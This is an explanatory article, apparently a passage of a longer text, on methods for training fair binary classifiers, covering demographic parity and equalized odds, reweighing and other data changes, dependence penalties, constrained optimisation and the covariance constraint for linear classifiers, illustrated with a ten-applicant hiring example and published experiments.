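# Reweighting, dependence penalties and constrained optimisation for training fair classifiers, and where each fails

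## Group fairness and three ways to train for it

A binary classifier predicts which of two classes a case belongs to, such as whether a borrower will repay or default, or whether an employer would hire or reject an applicant. A training algorithm picks the classifier's rule from past cases with known outcomes, so if past decisions favoured men over women, the rule usually does too. Fair classification is the branch of machine learning that tries to prevent this, and most of its methods are applied before or during training.

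Each training example consists of features X (education, income, job history), a label Y that equals 1 for the good outcome and 0 for the bad one, and a sensitive attribute A, such as sex or race, that defines the groups being compared. Most classifiers compute a score R, which rises with the estimated chance that Y = 1, and make the positive prediction, Ŷ = 1, when R exceeds a threshold t. The model class, such as linear models, decision trees or neural networks, is the set of classifiers that training can choose from. Training searches this set for the classifier with the lowest training loss, which measures how badly the predictions miss the labels and ordinarily does not include A.

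### Three definitions and their gaps

Group fairness compares rates between groups. (A separate tradition, individual fairness, compares similar people with each other. Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, review the conflicts between the two.) The simplest rate is the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the positive prediction. Demographic parity holds when selection rates are equal:

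P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

The gap is the difference between the two groups' selection rates. With more than two groups, *Fairness in Machine Learning*, the guide to the Python library Fairlearn for fair training, defines it as the highest selection rate minus the lowest. You can measure the same gap in the labels before training anything. Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011) illustrates this with ten invented job applicants.

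| Applicant | Sex | Job applied for | Education | Origin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | man | board | high school | native | accepted |
| 2 | man | board | university | native | accepted |
| 3 | man | board | high school | native | accepted |
| 4 | man | healthcare | high school | non-native | accepted |
| 5 | man | healthcare | university | non-native | rejected |
| 6 | woman | education | university | non-native | rejected |
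| 7 | woman | education | high school | native | rejected |
| 8 | woman | healthcare | none | native | accepted |
| 9 | woman | education | university | non-native | rejected |
| 10 | woman | board | high school | native | accepted |

The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women, so the gap is 4/5 − 2/5, or 40 percentage points.

The other two definitions bring in the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed both. Equal opportunity holds when true-positive rates are equal, so that people who would repay a loan get one equally often in each group:

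P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = 1)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for Y = 0, which requires equal false-positive rates as well. The gap for equal opportunity is again a plain difference. Equalized odds has two differences, and conventions for combining them vary. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) takes the larger. Benítez-Peña and colleagues average them, but their formula keeps the signs, so differences in opposite directions can cancel. The larger difference is therefore safer to report.

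The three gaps can differ widely for a single rule. The rule "accept everyone except applicants for education jobs" accepts all five men in the table and two of the five women, a selection gap of 60 points. It accepts everyone the employer accepted, so the equal-opportunity gap is zero. Among the applicants the employer rejected, it accepts the one man and none of the three women, so the equalized-odds gap is 100 points, though it is based on only four applicants.

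Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other, as long as it selected the same percentage of each. And where repayment rates differ between groups, even a perfect predictor violates it. Equalized odds always permits the perfect predictor, which is a strength when Y records a fact such as repayment but a weakness when Y records somebody's earlier decision. A classifier that copied the ten outcomes above exactly would have an equalized-odds gap of zero and would keep the whole 40-point selection gap. Kamiran and Calders measure selection rates because they have hiring records of this kind in mind.

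A classifier usually cannot satisfy both demographic parity and equalized odds. Suppose it satisfies equalized odds on the ten applicants, with true-positive rate p and false-positive rate q in each group. It selects 0.8p + 0.2q of the men and 0.4p + 0.6q of the women, a difference of 0.4(p − q). The difference is zero only when p = q, and then the classifier accepts suitable and unsuitable applicants equally often. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) cites earlier proofs that the main group criteria conflict except in trivial cases.

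### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Hiding A from the learner, an obvious remedy, may not close the selection gap. The rule about education jobs doesn't use sex and matches the employer's decisions on nine applicants out of ten, yet its selection gap is wider than the employer's because all three applicants for education jobs are women. Kamiran and Calders call this the redlining effect. Hardt and colleagues use the term redundant encodings for features that can predict the group.

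Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deletion by training a decision tree with and without the sensitive attribute. On census income data, used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, removing sex raised the selection gap slightly, from 16.48% to 16.65%. On the 2001 Dutch census, used to predict whether a person has a high-level occupation, the gap fell from 34.91% to 17.92%. The drops were small for German credit records (11.09% to 9.32%) and data on violent crime in US communities (40.14% to 38.07%). Deletion can therefore help substantially, as in the Dutch case, but it left a gap of at least 9 points in all four datasets. It probably failed on the income data because those records also include a family-relationship field, where values such as "husband" and "wife" still reveal the sex of almost all married people.

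Deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't always satisfy the law either. Kamiran and Calders point to Australia's Sex Discrimination Act of 1984, which also covers less favourable treatment based on characteristics that people of one sex generally have.

### Changing the data, adding a penalty, imposing a constraint

If hiding group membership from a classifier doesn't make it fair, training has to use that information. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) surveys 341 publications, of which 123 cover methods that alter the data before training, 212 cover methods that alter the training itself and 56 cover methods that adjust the finished model's output. Some publications cover more than one type. Penalties and constraints both alter the training itself.

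Changing the training data requires no change to the learner. The analyst relabels some examples, duplicates or drops others, or gives them unequal weights (in the table, accepted women would count for more and accepted men for less), and then trains as usual. This works with almost any learner, and Kamiran and Calders resample the rows for learners that don't accept weights. The analyst needs to know each person's group only while preparing the data. *Task-tailored Pre-processing* (2026) adds two practical advantages: the distributor can prepare the data before release, and the method works with old black-box systems that nobody can modify. The weakness is that training includes no check on the predictions. Kamiran and Calders argue only that a classifier is likely to discriminate less if its training data do not discriminate, and Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions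 Approach to Fair Classification*, found that substantial unfairness often remained in practice.

A dependence penalty is a term added to the training loss. The learner minimises loss + c · D, where D grows with the statistical dependence between prediction and group, and the coefficient c sets how much weight D gets. The analyst must be able to change the learner's objective, and models trained by gradient descent also need a D with usable gradients, so many of these methods work for only one type of model. Training requires each person's group, but prediction requires it only if group is also a feature. A given value of c doesn't correspond to a particular gap between groups, so the analyst has to train with several values and measure the gap each one produces.

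Constrained optimisation minimises the loss while keeping the gap at or below a chosen limit ε, such as 2 points. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, prefer constraints to penalties because a limit means the same thing however many others apply, whereas the effect of one penalty weight depends on the others. Agarwal and colleagues repeatedly train an ordinary learner on reweighted data, so the learner only has to accept weights. Their method returns a randomised classifier, which is a probability distribution over classifiers from which a new one is drawn for each decision. Solvers based on gradient descent need a differentiable model. Both kinds of solver need to know the group in training but not at prediction. A classifier that meets the limit on the training data may still exceed it on new data.

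Penalties and constraints are closer than they look. The standard way to solve the constrained problem is to attach a Lagrange multiplier λ ≥ 0, a price on violating the constraint, and to solve

min over models, max over λ: loss + λ · (gap − ε)

For any fixed λ, the term λε is constant, leaving a penalty with coefficient λ. In constrained optimisation, however, λ rises while the gap exceeds ε and falls towards zero when the gap is below ε. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the fixed penalty as the special case in which the multiplier stays at its starting value.

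When loss and gap are both convex functions of the model's parameters, some fixed penalty coefficient gives the constrained solution, so the choice between a penalty and a constraint is mostly one of convenience. Without convexity, there may be no such coefficient. Ramirez and colleagues show this with the problem of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. With ε = 0.5, the solution is x = π/6, but no value of c makes minimising cos x + c · sin x give that answer. Every c below 1 gives x = π/2, which violates the limit, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which meets the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. Using a multiplier that changes during training does not always fix this, since Cotter and colleagues point out that it can make training oscillate without ever settling in non-convex problems. On this small problem, though, Ramirez and colleagues did recover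 the right answer with a suitably damped update.

### Surrogates

Penalties and constraints both depend on selection rates, which gradient descent can't optimise directly because they count yes-or-no predictions. A very small change to a model's parameters usually moves nobody across the threshold, so the rate stays the same and its gradient is zero. A slightly larger change moves one woman in the table across, and the women's rate jumps by 20 points. The usual solution is to replace the rate with a smooth or convex surrogate. If d is the signed distance of a person's score from the threshold, the exact rate averages a step function that is 1 when d > 0 and 0 otherwise, and the surrogate averages some smoother φ(d).

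*Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) calls the discrepancy between the smooth surrogate and the real fairness measure the "surrogate-fairness gap". The gap can be large, for example with the linear surrogate φ(d) = d, which amounts to measuring the covariance between score and group. If the five men have distances 1, 1, 1, 1 and −4 from the threshold, and the five women have 3, 3, −2, −2 and −2, both averages are zero because the people far from the threshold offset those closer to it on the other side. The surrogate therefore indicates perfect parity, although the real selection rates are 80% for men and 40% for women. Yao and colleagues attribute much of the trouble with unbounded surrogates to points far from the threshold, such as the man at −4.

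A surrogate that stays between 0 and 1 limits how far the surrogate gap can differ from the real gap. Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, adapt a bound from Yao and colleagues. If φ is symmetric about the point (0, ½) and comes within γ of 0 or 1 for every training example, with γ below ½, then a surrogate gap of at most ε guarantees a real gap of at most ε + γ on the training data. For the ten distances above, the S-shaped sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−d)) gives a surrogate gap of 13.6 points and a γ of 26.9 points, so the bound is 40.5 points, against a real gap of 40. Multiplying the distances by ten before applying the sigmoid gives a surrogate gap of 40 points. However, these surrogates make the optimisation problem nonconvex, so it is no longer guaranteed to have a single best value that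 simple methods can find. Khatti and colleagues report that steeper curves did not make their own training harder.

### A yardstick outside training

Hardt and colleagues leave training unchanged and instead choose a separate threshold t_A for each group, so that Ŷ = 1 when an ordinary classifier's score R exceeds t_A. With continuous scores, equal opportunity needs only one threshold per group. Equalized odds has to match two rates at once, so it may require choosing randomly between two thresholds within a group.

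Group-specific thresholds require knowing a person's group at the moment of decision. Kamiran and Calders rule them out because using sex to decide is legally risky and fits poorly with the aim of making decisions that don't depend on sex. They still treat such rules as "top-lines", since a classifier without access to the group has less information and in theory cannot do better. The thresholds are therefore a useful benchmark for training methods. Cruz and Hardt used them this way on US census data and found no method that beat them.

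Any such comparison involves two quantities, accuracy and gap, and can be made using the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other model is at least as good on both and better on one. For the ten applicants, copying the employer's decisions gives 100% accuracy and a 40-point gap. Changing one accepted man to a rejection gives 90% accuracy and a 20-point gap. Also accepting one of the rejected women gives 80% accuracy and no gap. These three models are on the frontier. The rule about education jobs, with 90% accuracy and a 60-point gap, is not, because the second model is equally accurate and has a third of the gap.

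Of two models on the frontier, neither is better on both accuracy and the fairness gap, so a comparison of methods has to measure accuracy at the same gap. Cruz and Hardt found that earlier comparisons often required thresholding to reach exact equality between groups while allowing the competing methods some gap.

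## Reweighing and other changes to the training data

### The four weights

Reweighing changes neither the features nor the labels. Kamiran and Calders give each training example a weight that depends only on the person's group and label, so two groups and two labels produce four weights. The weights have to make label and group statistically independent while keeping the total for each group and each label as it was. Independence requires the weighted share of people with group a and label y to equal P(A = a) · P(Y = y). Their actual share is P(A = a, Y = y), so the weight is the ratio of the two:

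W(a, y) = P(A = a) · P(Y = y) / P(A = a, Y = y)

Half of the ten applicants in the previous section are women, and the employer accepted six of the ten. If sex and outcome were independent, accepted women would make up 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the applicants. They make up 20%, so each gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5.

| Applicants | Number | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
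|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted women | 2 | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 3 |
| Rejected women | 3 | 20% | 30% | 0.67 | 2 |
| Accepted men | 4 | 30% | 40% | 0.75 | 3 |
| Rejected men | 1 | 20% | 10% | 2 | 2 |

In the weighted data the employer accepts three out of five women and three out of five men, so the 40-point gap is gone. There are still five people of each sex and six acceptances.

A learner that supports weights multiplies each person's loss by that person's weight. Wrongly accepting the one rejected man now has a weight of 2, while wrongly rejecting an accepted man has a weight of 0.75. Learners that normally count people, such as decision trees, add up the people's weights instead.

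### Sampling and relabelling

For learners that don't accept weights, Kamiran and Calders build a new dataset in which the four kinds of applicant appear in their weighted numbers. Uniform sampling draws people of each kind at random, with replacement, until it reaches the weighted number. In the example, it draws three accepted women from the original two and two rejected women from the original three.

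Preferential sampling aims for the same numbers but chooses people near the decision boundary, assuming that discrimination most often affects borderline cases. It first trains a ranker, an ordinary classifier that estimates each person's chance of acceptance. Kamiran and Calders use naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic model, for the ten applicants. Preferential sampling would then duplicate applicant 8, the accepted woman with the lowest estimate (76%), and applicant 5, the only rejected man (30%). It would drop applicant 7, the rejected woman with the highest estimate (40%), and applicant 4, the accepted man with the lowest (69%).

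Their third technique, "massaging", changes labels. It turns some of the disadvantaged group's rejections into acceptances and the same number of the other group's acceptances into rejections, again starting with the borderline cases. The number of pairs needed is

M = gap × (number of women) × (number of men) / (total number)

which comes to 0.4 × 5 × 5 / 10 = 1 here. Applicant 7 becomes an acceptance and applicant 4 a rejection, leaving three acceptances in each group. Kamiran and Calders consider this more intrusive than reweighing, since the training data now contain outcomes that never happened.

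### The census experiment

Kamiran and Calders tested all of these on the census income data, which cover 48,842 people, about a third of them women. The share earning more than $50,000 is 19.45 percentage points higher among men than among women. They combined five treatments of the data (reweighing, uniform sampling, preferential sampling, and massaging with two different rankers) with five learners: a decision tree, naive Bayes, and nearest-neighbour classifiers using 1, 3 or 7 neighbours. They used 10-fold cross-validation and altered only the training data, so the accuracies and gaps below were measured on unaltered records.

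Preferential sampling cut the decision tree's selection gap from 16.48% to 3.32%, while accuracy fell from 86.05% to 84.3%. The tree could use sex at prediction in that run, but the results were very similar without it. Preferential sampling also cut the seven-neighbour classifier's gap from 17.93% to 0.11% when sex was unavailable at prediction.

To judge whether 1.75 points of accuracy is a high price, you can compare it with a crude alternative that Kamiran and Calders analyse, which is to flip some of a finished classifier's predictions at random within each group. They prove that even the best such scheme loses, on average,

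(2 × accuracy − 1) × (share of the smaller group) × (reduction in the gap)

For the tree this is 0.721 × 0.332 × 13.16, or about 3.1 points. Preferential sampling therefore cost a little over half as much as random flipping. (Accuracy on these data has a high floor: predicting a low income for everyone is right 76.3% of the time.)

Reweighing kept accuracy high, but it and uniform sampling gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and gap than massaging and preferential sampling did. A likely reason is that reweighing gives the same weight to everyone in a cell, including people whose predictions were never in doubt, whereas massaging and preferential sampling concentrate on the people whose predictions are easiest to change. Almost every combination still beat the baseline of deleting sex and the features most correlated with it.

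### Why balanced labels don't give balanced predictions

The case for reweighing assumes that a classifier trained on unbiased data will not learn a discriminatory pattern. *The more the merrier* (2025), a study of credit scoring that applies the weights by resampling, still states this assumption. The ten applicants are a counterexample. Suppose the learner may use only the type of job applied for. Without weights, it accepts board applicants (four acceptances, no rejections) and healthcare applicants (two acceptances, one rejection), and rejects education applicants (three rejections). With weights, the healthcare applicants have 2.25 units of acceptance against 2 of rejection, and the other two types remain unanimous. The learner therefore picks the same rule, with the same 60-point gap.

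The weights make the label independent of group, but a classifier predicts from the other columns of the data, and the weights don't make those independent of group. All three education applicants are still women and still have a rejection as their label.

In the limiting case, the features determine the label exactly, so that Y = f(X) for some rule f. The weighted loss of f on the training data is then zero whatever the weights, while any classifier that disagrees with f on a training example has a positive loss, because every weight is positive. If the model class contains f, then f remains the best classifier on the training data, and its selection gap equals the gap in the original labels. The ten applicants are such a case. The rule "accept board applicants, and healthcare applicants without a university education" reproduces all ten decisions without using sex, so no set of positive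 weights will displace it or remove its 40-point gap. Massaging would displace it, because f gets applicants 4 and 7 wrong once their labels have changed.

Weights therefore matter only when the model can't fit every training example, either because people with the same features have different labels or because the model class is too simple. Large neural networks can often fit every example, and a later section describes how the effect of weights can vanish in them.

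What if sex is one of the features? For people with the same features in group a, the weights multiply the odds of a positive label, p / (1 − p), by

W(a, 1) / W(a, 0) = (odds of a positive label overall) / (odds of a positive label in group a)

The overall odds are 6/4 = 1.5. The odds for women are 2/3, so their multiplier is 2.25, and the odds for men are 4, so theirs is 0.375. A learner that estimates these probabilities perfectly and accepts anyone above 50% in the weighted data will accept a woman whose original chance was above 31% and a man whose original chance was above 73%. In this ideal case, reweighing indirectly sets a separate threshold for each group. But the formula derives these thresholds from the two groups' base rates and does not account for how many people fall on either side of them. In the extreme case where every chance is 0 or 1, moving a threshold from 50% to 31%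 or 73% changes nobody's prediction.

Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, measured how much of the selection gap remains after reweighing. In each of 3,000 simulation runs, they drew 10,000 people for every condition, trained on 7,000 and tested on the other 3,000. The positive label, which stood for something like a medical diagnosis, occurred in 10% of group B and in about 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A. Group A made up either a fifth or half of the population. Group membership was a feature, and the labels were accurate. With logistic regression, reweighing reduced the selection gap from 4.1 to 2.1 percentage points when group A had the higher rate of positive labels, and from 3.8 to 1.7 points when its rate was lower.

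The odds formula explains why about half the gap remained. In the first of these conditions, belonging to group A added 0.7 to the logarithm of the odds for people who were otherwise alike. The groups' overall rates, 13.5% and 10%, differ by only 0.34 on the same scale, because averaging over people with very different chances shrinks the difference. The weights remove the 0.34, and the other 0.36 stays in the model. These conditions favoured reweighing, because the other features were independent of group and none encoded it redundantly, as the education jobs did.

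### Dependence on the learner, and the missing dial

The same weights can affect different learners differently. Ionescu and colleagues trained six classifiers on identical data and compared their false-negative rates (the share of true cases a classifier misses, or 1 minus the true-positive rate). When a small group had the lower event rate, reweighing cut that group's false-negative rate by 11.2 points with logistic regression, 5.4 with gradient boosting (an ensemble of many small trees) and 4.3 with a single decision tree. The reductions were smaller for the tree-based models partly because those models had smaller differences between the groups to begin with.

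Kamiran and Calders found that changing the data works better with unstable learners, whose output changes a lot when a few training examples change. They massaged the census data and varied the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 1 to 19. More neighbours make the classifier more stable, and both the gap and the accuracy rose as neighbours were added. This is not evidence that *weights* work best on flexible learners, because massaging alters labels instead. A classifier that copies its single nearest neighbour copies altered labels too, but in the limiting case the most flexible learners ignore weights.

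Reweighing also has no setting for the gap the analyst wants. The implementation in AIF360, an open-source toolkit of fairness methods, takes only the definitions of the two groups as settings and computes the four weights from the data. An analyst who would accept a gap of 5 points, or who finds 8 points left after training, has no setting to adjust. The analyst could easily move the weights part of the way towards 1, or beyond their usual values, but would still have to train a model to measure the resulting gap. The reduction to weighted classification, which includes reweighing as a special case, automates this kind of search. A later section covers the reduction and a direct comparison of the two methods.

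The formula is designed for demographic parity. Everyone in a cell has the same weight, so the mix of features within a cell doesn't change. Any given classifier therefore has the same true-positive and false-positive rates in each group on the weighted data as on the original data, and the weights don't directly equalise these rates across groups. This is easy to miss in practice. Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *BiMi Sheets*, checked the online documentation of 20 implementations of fairness methods. For AIF360's reweighing, they found no statement of which definition of fairness it targets or whether it guarantees anything.

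Reweighing can still narrow an equal-opportunity gap, because it changes which classifier the learner picks. In simulations by Ionescu and colleagues, it cut the gap with logistic regression from 10.3 to 2.1 points when group A, the smaller group, had the higher event rate. But 74% of that narrowing came from a rise in group A's false-negative rate from 30.7% to 36.8%, or about 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members of the group. The weights pull each group towards the overall event rate, which is always closer to the larger group's rate, so the smaller group moves further. Reweighing did worse with the decision tree, where it turned a gap of 0.3 points in the same condition into one of 4.3 points in the opposite direction.

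None of this showed up in overall accuracy, which changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition. That seems to me a strong reason to report error rates by group before and after reweighing when a screening test has reliable labels. If the labels undercount one group's cases, the shift may instead correct an error, as the section on biased labels discusses.

### Changing the features

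Other methods change the feature columns, which reweighing leaves alone. The simplest is linear correlation removal, which Fairlearn offers as its Correlation Remover. It fits a linear regression of each feature on the sensitive attribute and keeps only the part that the regression cannot predict. With two groups, this shifts each group's values so that both groups have the same average. Every linear score built from the shifted features then has the same average in both groups of the training data. The method equalises only averages, though, so the groups can still have very different selection rates, as with the linear surrogate in the previous section. A decision tree or neural network can also use any difference between groups in the spread of a feature's values. The method requires numerical features, and applying the shift to a new person requires knowing their group.

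Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, equalise the whole distribution of each feature. Their disparate impact remover finds a person's rank within their own group and replaces the value with the one at the same rank in a common distribution:

x′ = F*⁻¹(F_a(x))

Here F_a(x) is the share of group a with values up to x, and F*⁻¹(u) is the median of the groups' values at rank u, which for two groups is the midpoint. In the paper's invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. The method preserves the order of people within each group and leaves the labels unchanged. Unlike reweighing, it has a setting λ, between 0 and 1, that controls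 what fraction of the way each value moves towards its repaired value.

If a classifier uses one repaired feature and a single cut-off, it selects the same share of each group, apart from ties and sampling error. With several features this guarantee weakens, because the remover repairs each one separately. If age and income rose together among men but moved in opposite directions among women, the pair would still reveal sex, even though neither feature would alone. The remover also requires features with a natural order. Feldman and colleagues dropped unordered categories from their experiments, which for the ten applicants would mean dropping job type and origin. A new applicant's rank depends on their group, so the method is also open to the legal objection that Kamiran and Calders raise against using sex to decide.

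Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013), in *Learning Fair Representations*, replace the features altogether. Their method learns a set of prototypes, which are typical points v₁, v₂, … in the space of features, and describes each person by how close they are to each one. As a University of Toronto (2019) lecture presents it, the probability of assigning a person with features x to prototype k is

P(Z = k | x) ∝ exp(−d(x, v_k))

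where d is a distance. Training places the prototypes so that the two groups have similar average probabilities for each prototype, while the new description preserves as much as possible of the original features and still predicts the label. Each of these aims has its own coefficient, so, as with any penalty, the analyst has to find by trial which coefficients give an acceptable gap. An advantage that Zemel and colleagues stress is that other classification tasks can reuse the representation. The price is that a column such as "years of education" becomes a set of probabilities with no everyday meaning. Equal average probabilities also give equal average scores only when the score is a weighted sum of those probabilities, and even then the selection rates can differ.

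*Optimized Data Pre-Processing for Discrimination Prevention* (Calmon, Wei and colleagues, 2017) presents the method with the most explicit goals. The method computes a table of probabilities for changing each combination of group, features and label into another combination of features and label. It chooses the probabilities that minimise the difference between the old and new data distributions, subject to two kinds of limit. One caps the relative difference between groups in the rate of positive labels at ε. The other caps the expected change to any individual's record, using penalties that the analyst chooses, so that a very low credit score doesn't become a very high one. With suitable distance measures, the problem is convex and standard software can solve it.

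Calmon and colleagues tried this on about 5,000 records from COMPAS, a dataset of US defendants labelled by whether they reoffended. With ε = 0.1, the share of African-American men labelled as reoffending fell from 59.3% to 40.4%, and the share of Caucasian men fell from 43.0% to 40.4%. The women's rates, 39.3% and 36.7%, stayed the same. The limits can also conflict, and under a tighter cap on individual changes, no solution existed once ε fell to around 0.2.

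The limit ε applies to the new labels, not to the predictions of a model trained on them. Calmon and colleagues show that the predictions approximately meet the limit if the model can use the group and its predictions follow the same probabilities as the new labels. A classifier that accepts everyone above 50% doesn't meet the second condition, since it turns a 60% chance into a certain acceptance. Hiding the group from the model requires an additional constraint that makes the problem nonconvex. The method also works only with discrete features, and the table grows with the number of combinations of their values. For COMPAS, Calmon and colleagues used just three features (age group, severity of the charge and number of prior crimes), each with two or three values. The method also changes new cases at random, so two identical applicants may get different predictions.

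### The FairPrep benchmark

*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) introduces FairPrep, a benchmark for methods that change the training data, and applies it to reweighing and three of the feature-altering methods. The figures below are the gaps in the labels, in percentage points, before any model was trained.

| Dataset | Original | Reweighing | Learned fair representations | Disparate impact remover | Optimised pre-processing |
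|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 19.5 | 0 | 4.3 | 19.5 | 5.0 |
| COMPAS | 13.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 13.5 | 5.4 |
| German credit | 7.5 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Reweighing scores zero because its formula makes the label gap zero on any dataset, and the disparate impact remover leaves the gap unchanged because it doesn't change the labels. Oldfield and colleagues conclude that the remover has limited impact on its own, but a test of labels cannot show that, since any effect would appear in the predictions of a model trained on the repaired features.

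The results for learned fair representations are more informative because that implementation also outputs new labels. On COMPAS, it reduced the number of positive labels from 2,795 to 161 out of 5,278. On German credit, it labelled all 1,000 applicants good risks, which closes the gap but leaves a classifier nothing to learn. Optimised pre-processing kept the share of positive labels within about 1.3 percentage points of the original on all three datasets. It also reduced the gap on all three, but only by about a third on German credit.

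Reweighing is the only method for which Oldfield and colleagues publish results from trained models. They used logistic regression on the census income data and varied the decision threshold from 0.01 to 0.99. After reweighing, the selection gap stayed closer to zero across the range, and balanced accuracy (the average of the true-positive and true-negative rates) was comparable to that of the original model. The differences in error rates between groups still fluctuated with the threshold.

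## The covariance constraint for linear classifiers

Linear correlation removal changes the features so that every linear score has the same average in both groups. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Constraints*, leave the features unchanged and impose a similar condition on the classifier during training, by limiting the covariance between a person's group and their score. The resulting optimisation problem is easy to solve, but the constraint nearly equalises selection rates on some datasets and barely changes them on others.

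### Why selection rates are hard to constrain

Zafar and colleagues measure fairness with the "80% rule", which the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission supports. It requires the lower of two groups' selection rates to be at least 80% of the higher. When a classifier selects few people, the rule allows only a small gap between the rates. If men have the higher rate, at 20%, the classifier must select at least 16% of women, a gap of at most 4 percentage points.

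Putting such a rule directly into training is difficult, partly because of the flatness described in the first section. The set of classifiers with equal selection rates also isn't convex, so averaging two acceptable classifiers may produce an unacceptable one. For example, adding a large enough constant to any score makes the classifier accept everyone, and subtracting the same constant makes it reject everyone. Both versions have equal selection rates, but averaging their parameters gives back the original score, which may have a large gap. Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk (2024), in *Fair and Accurate Regression*, note that optimising the exact gap is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in every case.

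### The covariance and the convex problem

The decision-boundary covariance is

Cov = (1/N) · Σᵢ (Aᵢ − Ā) · dᵢ

where N is the number of people in the training data, Ā is the share of them with A = 1, and dᵢ is person i's signed score, which is positive for an acceptance. A little algebra turns this into

Cov = Ā(1 − Ā) · (average score where A = 1 − average score where A = 0)

so a covariance of zero means that the two groups have the same average score.

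In a linear classifier, dᵢ = θᵀxᵢ, the sum of the person's features multiplied by the weights θ. (One feature always equals 1, and its weight is the intercept.) The covariance is then linear in θ, and a limit on it keeps the training problem convex. For logistic regression, with y = 1 for the good outcome and −1 for the bad one, the problem is

minimise Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢθᵀxᵢ)) subject to −c ≤ Cov ≤ c

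When c = 0, the weight vector must be perpendicular to the line between the two groups' average feature vectors, but is otherwise unconstrained.

A support vector machine looks for the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. The same two inequalities fit into its training problem:

minimise ‖θ‖² + C · Σᵢ ξᵢ subject to yᵢθᵀxᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and −c ≤ Cov ≤ c

Here ξᵢ measures how far person i falls inside the margin or on the wrong side of it, and C sets how heavily this is penalised. Support vector machines can also draw curved boundaries by scoring people by their similarity to the training examples. The score becomes g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼyⱼk(x, xⱼ), where the kernel k measures similarity and training sets the weights αⱼ ≥ 0. With g(xᵢ) in place of θᵀxᵢ, the covariance is linear in α, so the kernel version is convex too.

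The constraint's main attraction is that it keeps the training problem convex, so a standard solver can find the best classifier for a given c without making training much more complex. No other classifier in the model class improves on both its loss and its covariance. An analyst can protect several attributes at once by adding a pair of inequalities for each, or a pair for each value if an attribute such as race has more than two. The sensitive attribute appears only in the constraint, not among the features, so the classifier can be used without knowing anyone's group, which avoids the legal objection to group-specific thresholds.

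The limit c is harder to interpret. Halving every weight in θ halves the covariance without changing any predictions, so a classifier can meet a positive limit partly by shrinking its scores. The factor Ā(1 − Ā) also makes a given c looser when one group is small. The average scores of two equal-sized groups can differ by up to 4c, but if one group is 1% of the population, they can differ by up to about 101c. Zafar and colleagues avoid this second problem in their tests with race by setting each limit as a fraction of the unconstrained classifier's covariance.

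### Capping the loss instead

US discrimination law has a "business necessity" clause, under which an employer may justify some disparity in outcomes, provided it is the smallest disparity compatible with the employer's needs. To fit this clause, Zafar and colleagues reverse the problem:

minimise |Cov| subject to L(θ) ≤ (1 + γ) · L(θ*)

where L is the training loss, θ* is the unconstrained solution and γ is the extra loss that the employer will tolerate. A γ of 0.05 allows the loss to rise by 5%. Zafar and colleagues suggest that γ = 0 gives the most fairness available at no cost in accuracy. For logistic regression, however, only one set of training scores achieves the minimum loss, so γ = 0 simply returns the original predictions.

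A second version sets a separate cap for each person, so the analyst can stop chosen people in the training data from losing a positive prediction.

### The census and bank tests

Zafar and colleagues tested the constraint on two datasets. The census income data covered 45,222 people, with sex as the sensitive attribute. The bank data covered 41,188 clients, and the task was to predict whether a client would subscribe to a term deposit. The sensitive attribute was whether the client was aged 25 to 60. In the census labels, 31% of men and 11% of women had high incomes, a ratio of 36%. In the bank labels, 10% of clients aged 25 to 60 had subscribed, against 34% of the others, a ratio of 30%.

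They trained logistic regression and support vector machines with a range of limits, c, on the covariance, using five random splits into training and test data. As c fell, the ratio of selection rates rose, and on the training data it reached 100% at zero covariance. The loss of accuracy was often small. Preferential sampling with the same two learners did worst and never satisfied the 80% rule. Logistic regression and support vector machines are comparatively stable, so this fits Kamiran and Calders's finding that changing the data works better with unstable learners. A logistic regression with a dependence penalty did slightly worse than the covariance constraint on the census data and slightly better on the bank data, but it used each person's group to make predictions.

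The classifiers reached parity on the census data by accepting more women and fewer men, but on the bank data they only rejected more of the youngest and oldest clients, because this reduced accuracy less. A bank looking for customers would probably not want that, so Zafar and colleagues also tried the version with a cap for each person, and protected from rejection everyone in the favoured group whom the original classifier had accepted. The new classifier accepted more people from both groups but was less accurate at the same ratio.

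When the sensitive attribute was race, or sex and race together, selection rates became nearly equal with a modest loss of accuracy. The exception was the racial category "Other", which had only 353 people, too few to estimate the covariance well.

Zafar and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between covariance and selection rates is "only empirically observed". Any exact relation would depend on the classifier and the dataset.

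### Equal averages, unequal selection rates

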